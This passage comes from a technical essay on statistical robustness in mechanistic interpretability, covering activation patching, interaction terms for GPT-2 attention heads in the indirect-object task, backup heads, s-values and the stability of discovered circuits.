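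Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, calculated E-values in that situation. They asked ten language models comparison questions, such as which of two rivers is longer, and looked for cues that swayed the answers. These cues included the order in which the question mentioned the rivers, which river was more popular (judged by page views), and how closely each name was associated with words like "longest". They also asked the models for the rivers' lengths and recorded whether those numbers put the rivers in the right order.

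Cues like these are correlated, since famous mountains tend to be tall. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected a subset of questions in which all 16 combinations of the four yes-or-no features were equally common. For each feature, they divided the rate of correct answers when the feature favoured the right answer by the rate when it didn't. Mention order had the largest effect, almost doubling the rate of correct answers for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model (E-value 3.28). The E-values for popularity and word association were about 1.1 to 1.6, and those for the model's own numbers were above 2 in the larger models.

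The highest of these E-values belongs to the cue that least needs one. Lehmann and colleagues put every pair to the model in both orders, so nothing about the two rivers could make one order more common than the other. Mention order was in effect an experimental treatment. Nobody assigned popularity, though, and a famous river differs from an obscure one in many ways besides page views. An E-value of 1.1 to 1.6 gives little protection there. (The risk ratios that the paper reports for popularity, 1.1 to 1.25, would give slightly higher E-values, from 1.4 to 1.8.)

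The paper describes the result for the model's own numbers as comparatively strong evidence of a causal effect, but the size of the gap between the two lengths is an obvious confounder. When one river is ten times as long as the other, even rough numbers will rank them correctly, and the model will probably also answer the comparison correctly by other means. The balanced subset doesn't control for this gap. Suppose easy pairs raised accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 100%, a ratio of 2. To explain away a risk ratio of 1.5, which is roughly what the largest models showed, easy pairs would have to be three times as common among the pairs that the model's numbers ranked correctly as among those they ranked incorrectly. That is a large imbalance, but the true lengths are in the dataset, so an analyst could measure it and adjust for the gap.

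These E-values also depend on whether the analyst counts right or wrong answers. If a cue raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, the risk ratio for a right answer is 1.5 and its E-value is about 2.4. The same cue cuts errors from 40% to 10%, which gives a risk ratio of 4 after inversion and an E-value of about 7.5. For a rare disease the choice is clear, because studies report the risk of getting it. For a model that is right more often than not, either choice is reasonable, so the analyst should report which one they used. Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing risk ratios across models for a related reason, which is that the same gain in accuracy gives a smaller ratio when baseline accuracy is higher.

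### What patching still assumes

A patching result still depends on assumptions after confounding is removed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, name three that researchers usually leave unstated: that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also report that none of another 30 papers had such a section, but the coders for that set saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text contained one.

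For a claim that one component mediates a behaviour, four choices matter most.

| Choice | What the researcher assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption distribution | The corrupted prompts change what the claim is about and little else | L5H5 has the second-largest NIE when no name repeats, and falls out of the top 26 when the names are swapped |
| Replacement value | The activation written in removes the component's information and nothing more | Zero, an average and another run's value can each remove a different amount |
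| Feature basis | The patched head, neuron or direction is a unit that the model uses | A patched direction may work through a pathway that is normally inactive |
| Effect of the component alone | The measured effect belongs to the component, whatever the rest of the model is doing | L9H9 has an effect of 0.294 or 2.575, depending on which prompt the rest of the model receives |

Causal analysis can't validate the choice of feature basis, however much computing it uses. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that causal inference starts only after someone has defined the variables, and can't validate those definitions. It cites the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's question of whether obesity causes death, which has no answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change. The same problem arose in the semaglutide trial, where the answer depended on whether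 the analysis used waist size or body weight.

Joshi and colleagues also doubt counterfactual claims, which describe what a model would have done with the same prompt but a different internal state. They consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims that specify exact values in a named head, since anyone can set those values and run the model. The doubt is fair for claims about changing a concept such as sentiment, because someone has to decide which values amount to that change.

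Researchers can vary the first three choices (the prompts, the values and the units) one at a time. They can't vary the assumption that an effect belongs to the component alone in this way, but four runs of the model are enough to measure how far it fails.

### Four forward passes

A head can receive the clean or the corrupted prompt, and so can everything that bypasses it. That makes four combinations, and the outcomes are Y(a), Y(a, M(a′)), Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′), where a is the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one. Noising compares the two runs in which the rest of the model is clean:

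NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Denoising compares the two in which the rest is corrupted. The result is the pure indirect effect (PIE):

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction term:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

So the identity NIE = PIE + INT holds for every component and every pair of prompts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for what epidemiologists call mediated interaction. In a trial, researchers would have to infer two of the four terms under assumptions like sequential ignorability. In the hand calculation for semaglutide, the indirect effect was about −0.14 events per 100 person-years with the drug held fixed and roughly zero with placebo held fixed, so nearly all of the −0.14 was interaction.

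Heimersheim and Nanda's toy cases show what the sign of INT means. In these cases, the model needs either both of two parts or just one of them. Here the parts are the component and the rest of the model, and success scores 1.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a), everything clean | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a′)), only the component corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)), only the component clean | 0 | 1 |
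| Y(a′), everything corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 |
| INT | +1 | −1 |
| NIE | 1 | 0 |

Noising and denoising each miss the component in one of the cases, although the total effect is 1 in both.

The name mover L9H9 is close to the second case. Its PIE is 2.575 and its INT is −2.281, so its NIE, the sum of the two, is 0.294. In an otherwise clean run, several other heads also copy the right name to the output, and corrupting L9H9 alone does little damage. Another name mover, L9H6, has a PIE of 1.085 and an INT of −1.558, so its NIE is −0.473, and corrupting this head improves the model's performance on the task. Epidemiologists see reversals like this too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a study in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older ones.

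Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE the effect that flows exclusively through the component, and describe INT as inflating or deflating the NIE. The algebra doesn't favour either quantity, since PIE = NIE − INT is equally true. The PIE also depends on the rest of the model, which is processing the corrupted prompt when the PIE is measured. The NIE measures what breaks when a head fails in a working model, and the PIE measures what the head can restore by itself. When INT is large, the head has no single effect that holds regardless of what the rest of the model is doing.

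### How large the interaction can get

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what determines the size of INT. A component and its bypass both add to the residual stream, so the outcome is some function Ψ of their sum. Let z′ be the stream on the corrupted prompt, δ_M the change in the component's output from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and δ_B the change in what bypasses it. The stream in the four runs is then z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram P.

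INT measures whether moving along δ_M changes the outcome by a different amount once the stream has also moved along δ_B. If Ψ is smooth, this is the second derivative of Ψ in those two directions, averaged over the parallelogram:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∇²Ψ. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max‖∇²Ψ‖

where the maximum is the sharpest curvature in any direction anywhere in P. As a check, suppose the component contributes a number m, the bypass a number b, and the outcome is 3m + 2b. There is no curvature, so INT is zero however far m and b move. If the outcome is m × b and both move from 0 to 1, the two changes have length 1, the curvature is 1, and INT is 1, which is exactly the bound.

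The bound is more useful for explanation than for calculation, because finding the maximum curvature of a deep network over a region is hard. INT itself takes four runs per head, but all heads share two of them, so computing it for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 290 runs per pair of prompts.

The bound explains why some studies see almost no interaction. If the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, δ_M and δ_B are small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by average NIE and again by average PIE, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corruption changes one word from singular to plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used names that never repeat. Both IOI results use the same model and task, so the difference comes from the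 corrupted prompts. The rankings differed more in larger models, with a correlation of 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL.

Rank correlation can overstate the disagreement because it weights every head equally. Most heads have almost no effect on IOI by either measure, so changes in their order lower the correlation without affecting the conclusions. But heads near the top also change rank, as L9H9 does.

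The same mathematics gives a reason to doubt a common test of circuit-finding methods. The test uses small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written code, so the right answer is known. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects are mostly additive. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. A method that ignores interaction could therefore do well on these models and badly on GPT-2.

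### Opposite errors in the two rankings

To solve IOI, GPT-2 small first notices that a name repeats. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads do this. S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other one. Backup name movers are heads that Wang and colleagues found by disabling the three name movers and looking for heads that then mattered more. Negative name movers push against the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured one or more heads of each kind over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with names that never repeat in the corrupted version:

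| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
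| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Ranking by NIE puts the name movers and their backups too low. These heads all write the answer directly to the output, so when one is missing from the clean run, the others compensate. Denoising shows the effect each head can have, because no other head writes the right name in the corrupted run. The four backups that behave much like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by PIE, but between 15 and 128 by NIE.

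Ranking by PIE instead misses most of the heads that detect repetition, which depend on their context. All nine are among the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that without a repeated name in the corrupted prompt, these heads have no repetition to detect. Another probable reason is that the corrupted prompt has all its names replaced, so it usually contains neither of the names that the logit difference compares. A name mover can't copy "Mary" from a sentence that doesn't mention Mary, even if the signal about which name repeats is restored.

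Subtracting INT to clean up the NIE ranking therefore reveals some heads that the ranking missed but hides others. Using both rankings finds more heads than using either alone, but some backup heads are hard to find with either.

### Backup heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three name movers, which seem essential, changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the eight documented backups as well causes 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation on ordinary text in many later layers of several models, although it was imperfect and noisy.

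If a backup head writes nothing until the name movers fail, removing it from the intact model changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that such a head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The PIE can't detect it either, because the head's activation in the clean run contains nothing to restore. Detecting it requires removing the name movers first.

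Gong and colleagues turn this into a score. They measure how much removing a head changes the model's output before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by the increase. The score places a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, worse than chance. So the method finds backups for these name movers in particular, and the user has to specify which heads to remove. The test also favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups in a similar way.

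Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that heads labelled "backup" do not all behave the same way. L10H2 fits the usual description, since its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have about the same NIE with or without the name movers. These three always write the name, so their negative INT must reflect overlap with other parts of the model. Whether a head counts as a backup may also depend on the measure, which differs between the two studies. Gong and colleagues use the change in the whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the logit difference after replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt.

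Ahmad and colleagues question whether compensating components are dormant. They tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. They turned these neurons' signal down in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, and measured how much other components contributed at each step. The contributions changed roughly linearly, whereas those of a component that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons from the start and did so less as the signal weakened. On this account, self-repair occurs because opposition that was already present decreases. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

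This fits the negative name movers well, since they lower the right answer's logit in the intact model. L9H9's NIE may be small partly because they lower it less when L9H9 stops promoting the name. The straight lines are weaker evidence against switching than they look, though, because each point is an average over several hundred pairs of statements. If a component switched on at a different level for each pair, the average could still rise smoothly.

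### Effects of whole groups

Researchers usually patch heads one at a time and then make claims about a set of them. For two heads A and B, the effect of corrupting both in an otherwise clean run is

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT, the cross-interaction, is how much either head's NIE changes once the other has been corrupted. Its sign runs the opposite way to that of INT. If two heads can each do the job alone, corrupting one makes the other more important and xINT is positive, whereas INT is negative for a head that the rest of the model can replace. Larger sets also have a term for every trio, every group of four and so on. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit form about 67 million groups of two or more.

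These terms can be large. Corrupting all 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, toward the wrong name, when the circuit is corrupted. The usual test of a circuit corrupts everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour survives, so it would detect the 1.44 but not the reversal.

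### Why the interaction term is worth keeping

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against looking for a better estimate with no interaction in it, partly because ranking by PIE creates its own errors, and partly because the only methods guaranteed to account for interaction would search through all those groups. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, who treat interaction as a finding with its own medical meaning. In a network, a large INT indicates that a head's measured importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The sign of INT suggests whether the head is replaceable or depends on others, and so which heads to test together.

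The sign of INT is only a hint about how heads interact. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers both have positive INT, but corrupting the S-inhibition heads makes the repetition-detecting heads less useful and the negative name movers less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret this pattern because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each head does, which hasn't been done for most circuits.

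A small INT is harder to interpret than a large one, because INT compares only two cases, one where the rest of the model is entirely clean and one where it is entirely corrupted. A head's effect can be similar in both and very different when only part of the model is corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that measuring INT lets researchers identify cases where they can trust their conclusions without a search over groups, but one of their own heads is a counterexample. The backup head L11H2 has an INT of 0.002, with a 95% interval that includes zero, so by this measure it hardly interacts with the rest of the model. Yet it lowers the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers are working and raises it by 0.24 when they are gone.

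Averaging can also hide interaction, because positive and negative values on different prompts cancel out. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the PIE varies between prompts by more than the size of its average. INT can be small just because the corrupted prompts resemble the clean ones. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names, INT nearly vanished, but none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by NIE.

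## Varying the corrupted inputs and finding the tipping point

The induction head L5H5 ranks near the top for IOI under one corruption and much lower under another, so a paper that used only one corruption would report only one of these rankings. An epidemiologist who doubted a mediation estimate would vary ρ until the finding disappeared. A researcher with a patching experiment has a more direct test, since they can change the corrupted prompts and rerun the model to see how different the prompts must be before the conclusion fails.

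### Declaring a distribution of input pairs

A claim about a behaviour covers many pairs of prompts, so the effect is an average that depends on which pairs go into it. Let D be the distribution from which the researcher draws a clean prompt a together with a corrupted prompt a′. Then

NIE(D) = E[Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))], with (a, a′) drawn from D

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, ICML 2026) defines a component's importance as the same average with the sign reversed.

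If the researcher has several ways of corrupting a prompt, D is a mixture of them:

NIE(D) = w₁NIE(D₁) + w₂NIE(D₂) + …

The weights add up to 1, and choosing them is part of stating the claim. The separate results belong next to the average, because an average of 0.3 could come from two corruptions that both give 0.3 or from one that gives 0.6 and one that gives 0.

A corruption is defensible if it removes the information that the claim is about and changes little else. It should also leave the model with an input of a kind it normally handles. Four corruptions have been common for the IOI prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to":

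| Corruption | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the other name | John and Mary … Mary gave | Which of the two names repeats |
| Replace all three names | Alice and Bob … Carol gave | The repetition and both original names |
| Replace the two names in the opening clause | Alice and Bob … John gave | The names to choose between, and the repetition |
| Add random noise to the second "John" | No readable text | Depends on the strength of the noise |

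Zhang and Nanda tried all four in 2023. They mainly compared noise, then a standard choice in research on factual recall, to replacing a word with a similar one. They gave 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", to GPT-2 XL and restored the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time (MLP layers process each position in the text separately). With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, suggesting that the model retrieves facts there, but the peak was barely visible with replaced words. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

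Zhang and Nanda's choice of corruption also affected which IOI heads they detected, meaning heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected one of the two duplicate-token heads when they added noise to the second name, and neither when they repeated the other name. They detected at most one of the three name movers with either corruption, but almost every technique detected all three when they corrupted the names in the opening clause instead.

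Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was breaking the model as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right answer. When a word is replaced so that the other name repeats, they pay similar attention to the new right answer, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, brought back the whole logit difference after a replacement but only about half of it after noise. Noise therefore fails the test that a corruption should change little else. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative, and replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks, but they recommended replacing words wherever possible.

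### The smallest reweighting that overturns a claim

The researcher can look for the tipping point once they have a set of defensible pairs and an effect for each. Suppose that patching a head has an effect of 0.5 on pairs that use one sentence template and −0.1 on pairs that use another, and that the first template makes up three quarters of the pairs. The mean effect is 0.35. If the second template made up a share q of the pairs, the mean would be 0.5 − 0.6q, which is zero when q is about 0.83. The claim that this head helps on average therefore holds unless the second template accounts for at least about 83% of prompts.

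That percentage is all anyone needs when there are only two groups. Real datasets vary in template, length, names and much else, so there are countless ways to reweight them, and the researcher needs a common measure of how large a reweighting is. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a new distribution P with the original D:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i)/D(i))

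The sum runs over the groups, or over the individual pairs. It is zero when P and D are the same, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the two templates, the shift from 25% to 83% comes to

0.83 × log(0.83/0.25) + 0.17 × log(0.17/0.75) ≈ 0.75 nats

The s-value is exp(−KL) for the smallest shift that brings the effect to zero, here exp(−0.75), or about 0.47. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift would be enough. The s-value falls toward 0 as the result becomes more stable, whereas the E-value rises.

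Nobody has to search through all the possible reweightings. For an average effect, the s-value is simply

s = minimum over λ of the mean of exp(λ × effect)

where the mean runs over the original pairs. The closest distribution with zero effect multiplies each pair's weight by exp(λ × effect) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the minimum is at λ = −4.5, which gives each pair from the second template 15 times the weight of a pair from the first. The formula then gives 0.75 × exp(−2.26) + 0.25 × exp(0.45), which is 0.47 again.

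If we keep only a share c of the pairs, the distribution shifts by −log c nats, so exp(−KL) equals c. An s-value of 0.47 therefore describes a shift as large as discarding 53% of the pairs.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from experience, treating values of s above 0.6 as a warning, but they say the threshold should depend on how much the distribution is likely to shift. If the effects follow a normal distribution, s = exp(−mean²/(2 × SD²)), where SD is the standard deviation across pairs, so s is 0.6 when the mean is about as large as the standard deviation.

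More data doesn't lower an s-value. With 100 pairs in the example, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.30 to 0.40. With 10,000 pairs, it would shrink to within 0.005 of the mean (slightly more if the researcher kept checking the results while adding prompts, which requires a confidence sequence). The s-value would be 0.47 in both cases.

The s-value also depends on the target. A claim that a head is important usually requires more than an effect above zero. If the researcher had said beforehand that an effect below 0.2 was too small to matter, the second template would need to make up only half of the prompts to overturn the claim. The smallest shift would then be 0.14 nats, and the s-value would be 0.87.

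If every pair has a positive effect, s is 0, because no weighted average of positive numbers is zero. But reweighting can only use pairs that someone has already tested, so a study of one template with one corruption could easily have an s-value of 0 and a finding that fails on the next template. Researchers therefore have to list the defensible corruptions before they compute s.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define directional s-values, which let only one feature of the data shift. To calculate one for templates, the researcher replaces each pair's effect with the average for its template and uses the same formula. In the example, the result is again 0.47, because all the negative effects come from one template. If negative effects were equally common in both templates, each template would average 0.35 and the directional s-value would be 0, so changing the mix of templates could not affect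 the conclusion.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the difference with Anscombe's quartet, four small invented datasets that look very different when plotted but have the same regression slope (0.5) and the same p-value (0.002). Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The first dataset's s-value is 0 if only the predictor's distribution can shift.

Like an E-value, an s-value can be calibrated against a measured quantity. Suppose that in ordinary text, 60% of sentences that call for IOI follow the second template. Moving the share from 25% to 60% is a shift of 0.27 nats, much less than the 0.75 needed to overturn the claim. The head would still help on average, but its average effect would fall to 0.14, less than half of what the study reported.

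### Worst cases and likely cases

The smallest shift that overturns a result may be one that never occurs. Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, give an example from a study that compared two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, using patients' Reddit posts. They searched for the smallest shift in body weight and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) that would reverse the study's conclusion. The resulting population had many people with high weight and low HbA1c, whereas in a US health survey the most common combination among people with diabetes was low weight and low HbA1c.

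The problem grows with the number of features that can shift. In a simulation with eight yes-or-no covariates, Dhawan and colleagues allowed between one and seven to shift together, far fewer than the number of ways prompts vary. As they let more covariates shift, the worst-case values all approached 1 and no longer distinguished one set of covariates from another.

They propose a Bayesian Sensitivity Value. The analyst first states a prior, a probability distribution over the shifts that might occur, preferably based on other datasets. The value is the prior-weighted average of exp(−KL) over the shifts that reverse the conclusion. In the template example, if every share q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average over q from 0.83 to 1 is 0.36, compared with the worst case of 0.47.

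This average can mislead on its own. When Dhawan and colleagues let only the distribution of body weight shift, the worst-case value was 0.52 and the Bayesian value, with a prior based on hospital data, was a reassuring 0.14. But 99% of the shifts drawn from that prior reversed the conclusion. The Bayesian value was low because those shifts were large. Dhawan and colleagues advise also reporting the probability of reversal, which is probably more useful to most readers.

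For the template example, the probability of reversal is 17% if all shares are equally likely. If the second template's share is between 10% and 50% in each of several collections of real text, and the researcher uses that range as the prior, the probability is zero. Such a prior is easier to get for prompts than for unmeasured confounders, because anyone can count templates in text. Dhawan and colleagues had to invent their priors for unmeasured confounding.

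### Removing prompts until the result reverses

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would change a conclusion. They developed the method for economics, where some well-known results depend on very little data. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. In the Oregon trial of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, removing less than 1% of the sample changed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other conclusions they checked held when they removed 5% or even 10% of the data.

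Most analyses have too many subsets of observations to try them all. There are over a billion ways to choose 4 observations from 400, so at one second per analysis the search would take more than 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead give each observation a weight of 1, calculate how fast the result would change if that weight fell, and remove the most influential observations first. Rerunning the analysis once without them shows whether the result actually reverses.

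This approximation is unnecessary for a plain average of patching effects. The researcher sorts the effects and removes the largest until the mean reaches zero. With 100 pairs in the template example, that means removing 70 of the 75 pairs with an effect of 0.5. The remaining 5 add up to 2.5, which cancels the total of −2.5 from the 25 pairs at −0.1. The second template makes up 25 of the 30 remaining pairs, or 83%, as before.

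The approximation would fail here. It assumes that each removal lowers the mean by the same amount, 0.0015, so removing all 75 would lower it by only about 0.11, and no subset would appear to reverse the result. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene activity, explains that the method works best for small subsets, and that a result that survives the loss of many observations is not a concern anyway. The approximation is more useful for complicated statistics, such as a regression coefficient.

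Removing a share of the pairs is one kind of reweighting, so the s-value is at least as large as the share that remains. If removing 1% of the prompts reverses a result, the s-value is at least 0.99. In the example, the s-value is 0.47 and the share that remains is 0.30. Removal has the advantage of identifying which prompts to read. If three prompts are responsible for a result, they may contain a name that the model splits into two pieces, so that the patch is applied to the wrong word.

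Some extreme values are caused by the metric rather than the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* studies circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that carry out a task. It measures a circuit's error as how far the share of the model's behaviour it reproduces is from 100%. For one prompt, the error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. The full model's measured behaviour on extreme prompts like this was close to zero, so dividing by it turned small differences between the circuit and the model into large errors. Normalised recovery has the same weakness, so it is safer to look for influential prompts in the unnormalised logit differences.

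Broderick and colleagues would interpret a result that fails this test as less applicable to populations slightly different from the one studied, but they don't recommend discarding it. They also show that a result can fail even with a large sample, no outliers and a correct model, because failure depends on how large the effect is relative to its variation between observations.

### How much circuits change from sample to sample

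Patching effects can vary widely between prompts. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small, on IOI and on a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt. For many connections, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. If the effects are roughly normal, that corresponds to an s-value of 0.14, well below the 0.6 warning level. But most studies of whole circuits estimate the effects from gradients. With one such method, edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, which would put the s-value above 0.6. Much of that instability would come from the approximation, so a claim about one component should use exact patching.

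Méloux and colleagues then tested what happens to whole circuits when the data change. They used EAP-IG, a refined version of EAP, on three tasks (IOI, the year task and subject–verb agreement) with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. They also reported circuit error, the share of inputs on which a circuit's output differs from the full model's.

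The average overlap was 0.561 between circuits from 100 bootstrap samples, 0.790 between circuits from freshly generated datasets and 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased prompts. The first of these means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, these averages cover different tasks. Their detailed results allow a comparison on the five combinations of model and task that all three tests have in common:

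| | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as published | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Overlap, same five combinations | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Circuit error, same five combinations | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The gap is wider on the matched combinations. It seems strange that resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than rewording them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes, even though particular connections vary with the sample. But the bootstrapped circuits were also much worse explanations. For IOI in the two Llama models, their outputs differed from the full model's on 66% and 69% of inputs, against 16% and 18% for the circuits from paraphrased prompts. Something besides resampling must differ between these tests, so the figures don't show that wording matters less than sampling.

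Changing the strength of the corruption also changed the circuits. Méloux and colleagues added noise to GPT-2 small's inputs at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. They recommend reporting a sweep like this, because a component that matters on both sides of the unstable region is a better candidate for a core mechanism than one that appears only within it. The 0.2 figure applies to this model and this way of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda's results are also a reason to check whether strong noise is damaging the model.

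Settings that have nothing to do with the prompts can matter even more. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the method, which differed in how they estimated effects, averaged them and replaced activations. They measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit:

| Task | Lowest overlap with the median circuit | Connections per circuit |
|---|---|---|
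| Year comparison | 0.086 | 10 to 33 |
| IOI | 0.071 | 3 to 12 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.531 | 16 to 25 |

The IOI figure means that a circuit of nine connections shared only one with a median circuit of six. All seven IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so none of them explains the behaviour. Their differences are therefore better evidence about the method than about how the model solves IOI.

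Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. At 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, with an overlap of 1.00. Under most settings, the method's circuit for that task has a single connection. An overlap threshold therefore means little without the circuit's size and error.

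Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which can reduce some of this instability. It follows each activation as the input moves gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and weights the gradients by how much the activation changes at each step, whereas EAP-IG weights every step equally. Using four samples of 1,000 prompts, they found that circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

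Overlap weights every connection equally, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, and a claim about one component can still hold when the rest of the circuit changes. When they varied several settings at once on the year task in GPT-2 small, the 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections, and half of those appeared in fewer than one circuit in ten. But the connection from L9H9 to the output appeared in 84% of the circuits. For a claim about L9H9, that figure and the head's exact effect under each corruption are more relevant than the average overlap.

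### Different circuits that perform alike

Low overlap might mean that a model solves a task differently on different inputs, or that several circuits describe one mechanism equally well and the method picks among them more or less at random. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations.

Makou and colleagues studied a task in which the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt. Given a sequence like A B C D … A B C, it has to predict D. They kept this rule fixed and varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three fresh datasets for each band. They used ACDC, a method that removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the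 output.

In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from running the method again. These circuits had an average overlap of 0.37, which made them look specialised, but circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. In every model, circuits had between 99.0% and 101.7% of their original accuracy on new data from their own band.

Makou and colleagues then added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core shared by all bands. These extra connections raised accuracy in the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly in their own band. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the shared core. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement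 gave similar results.

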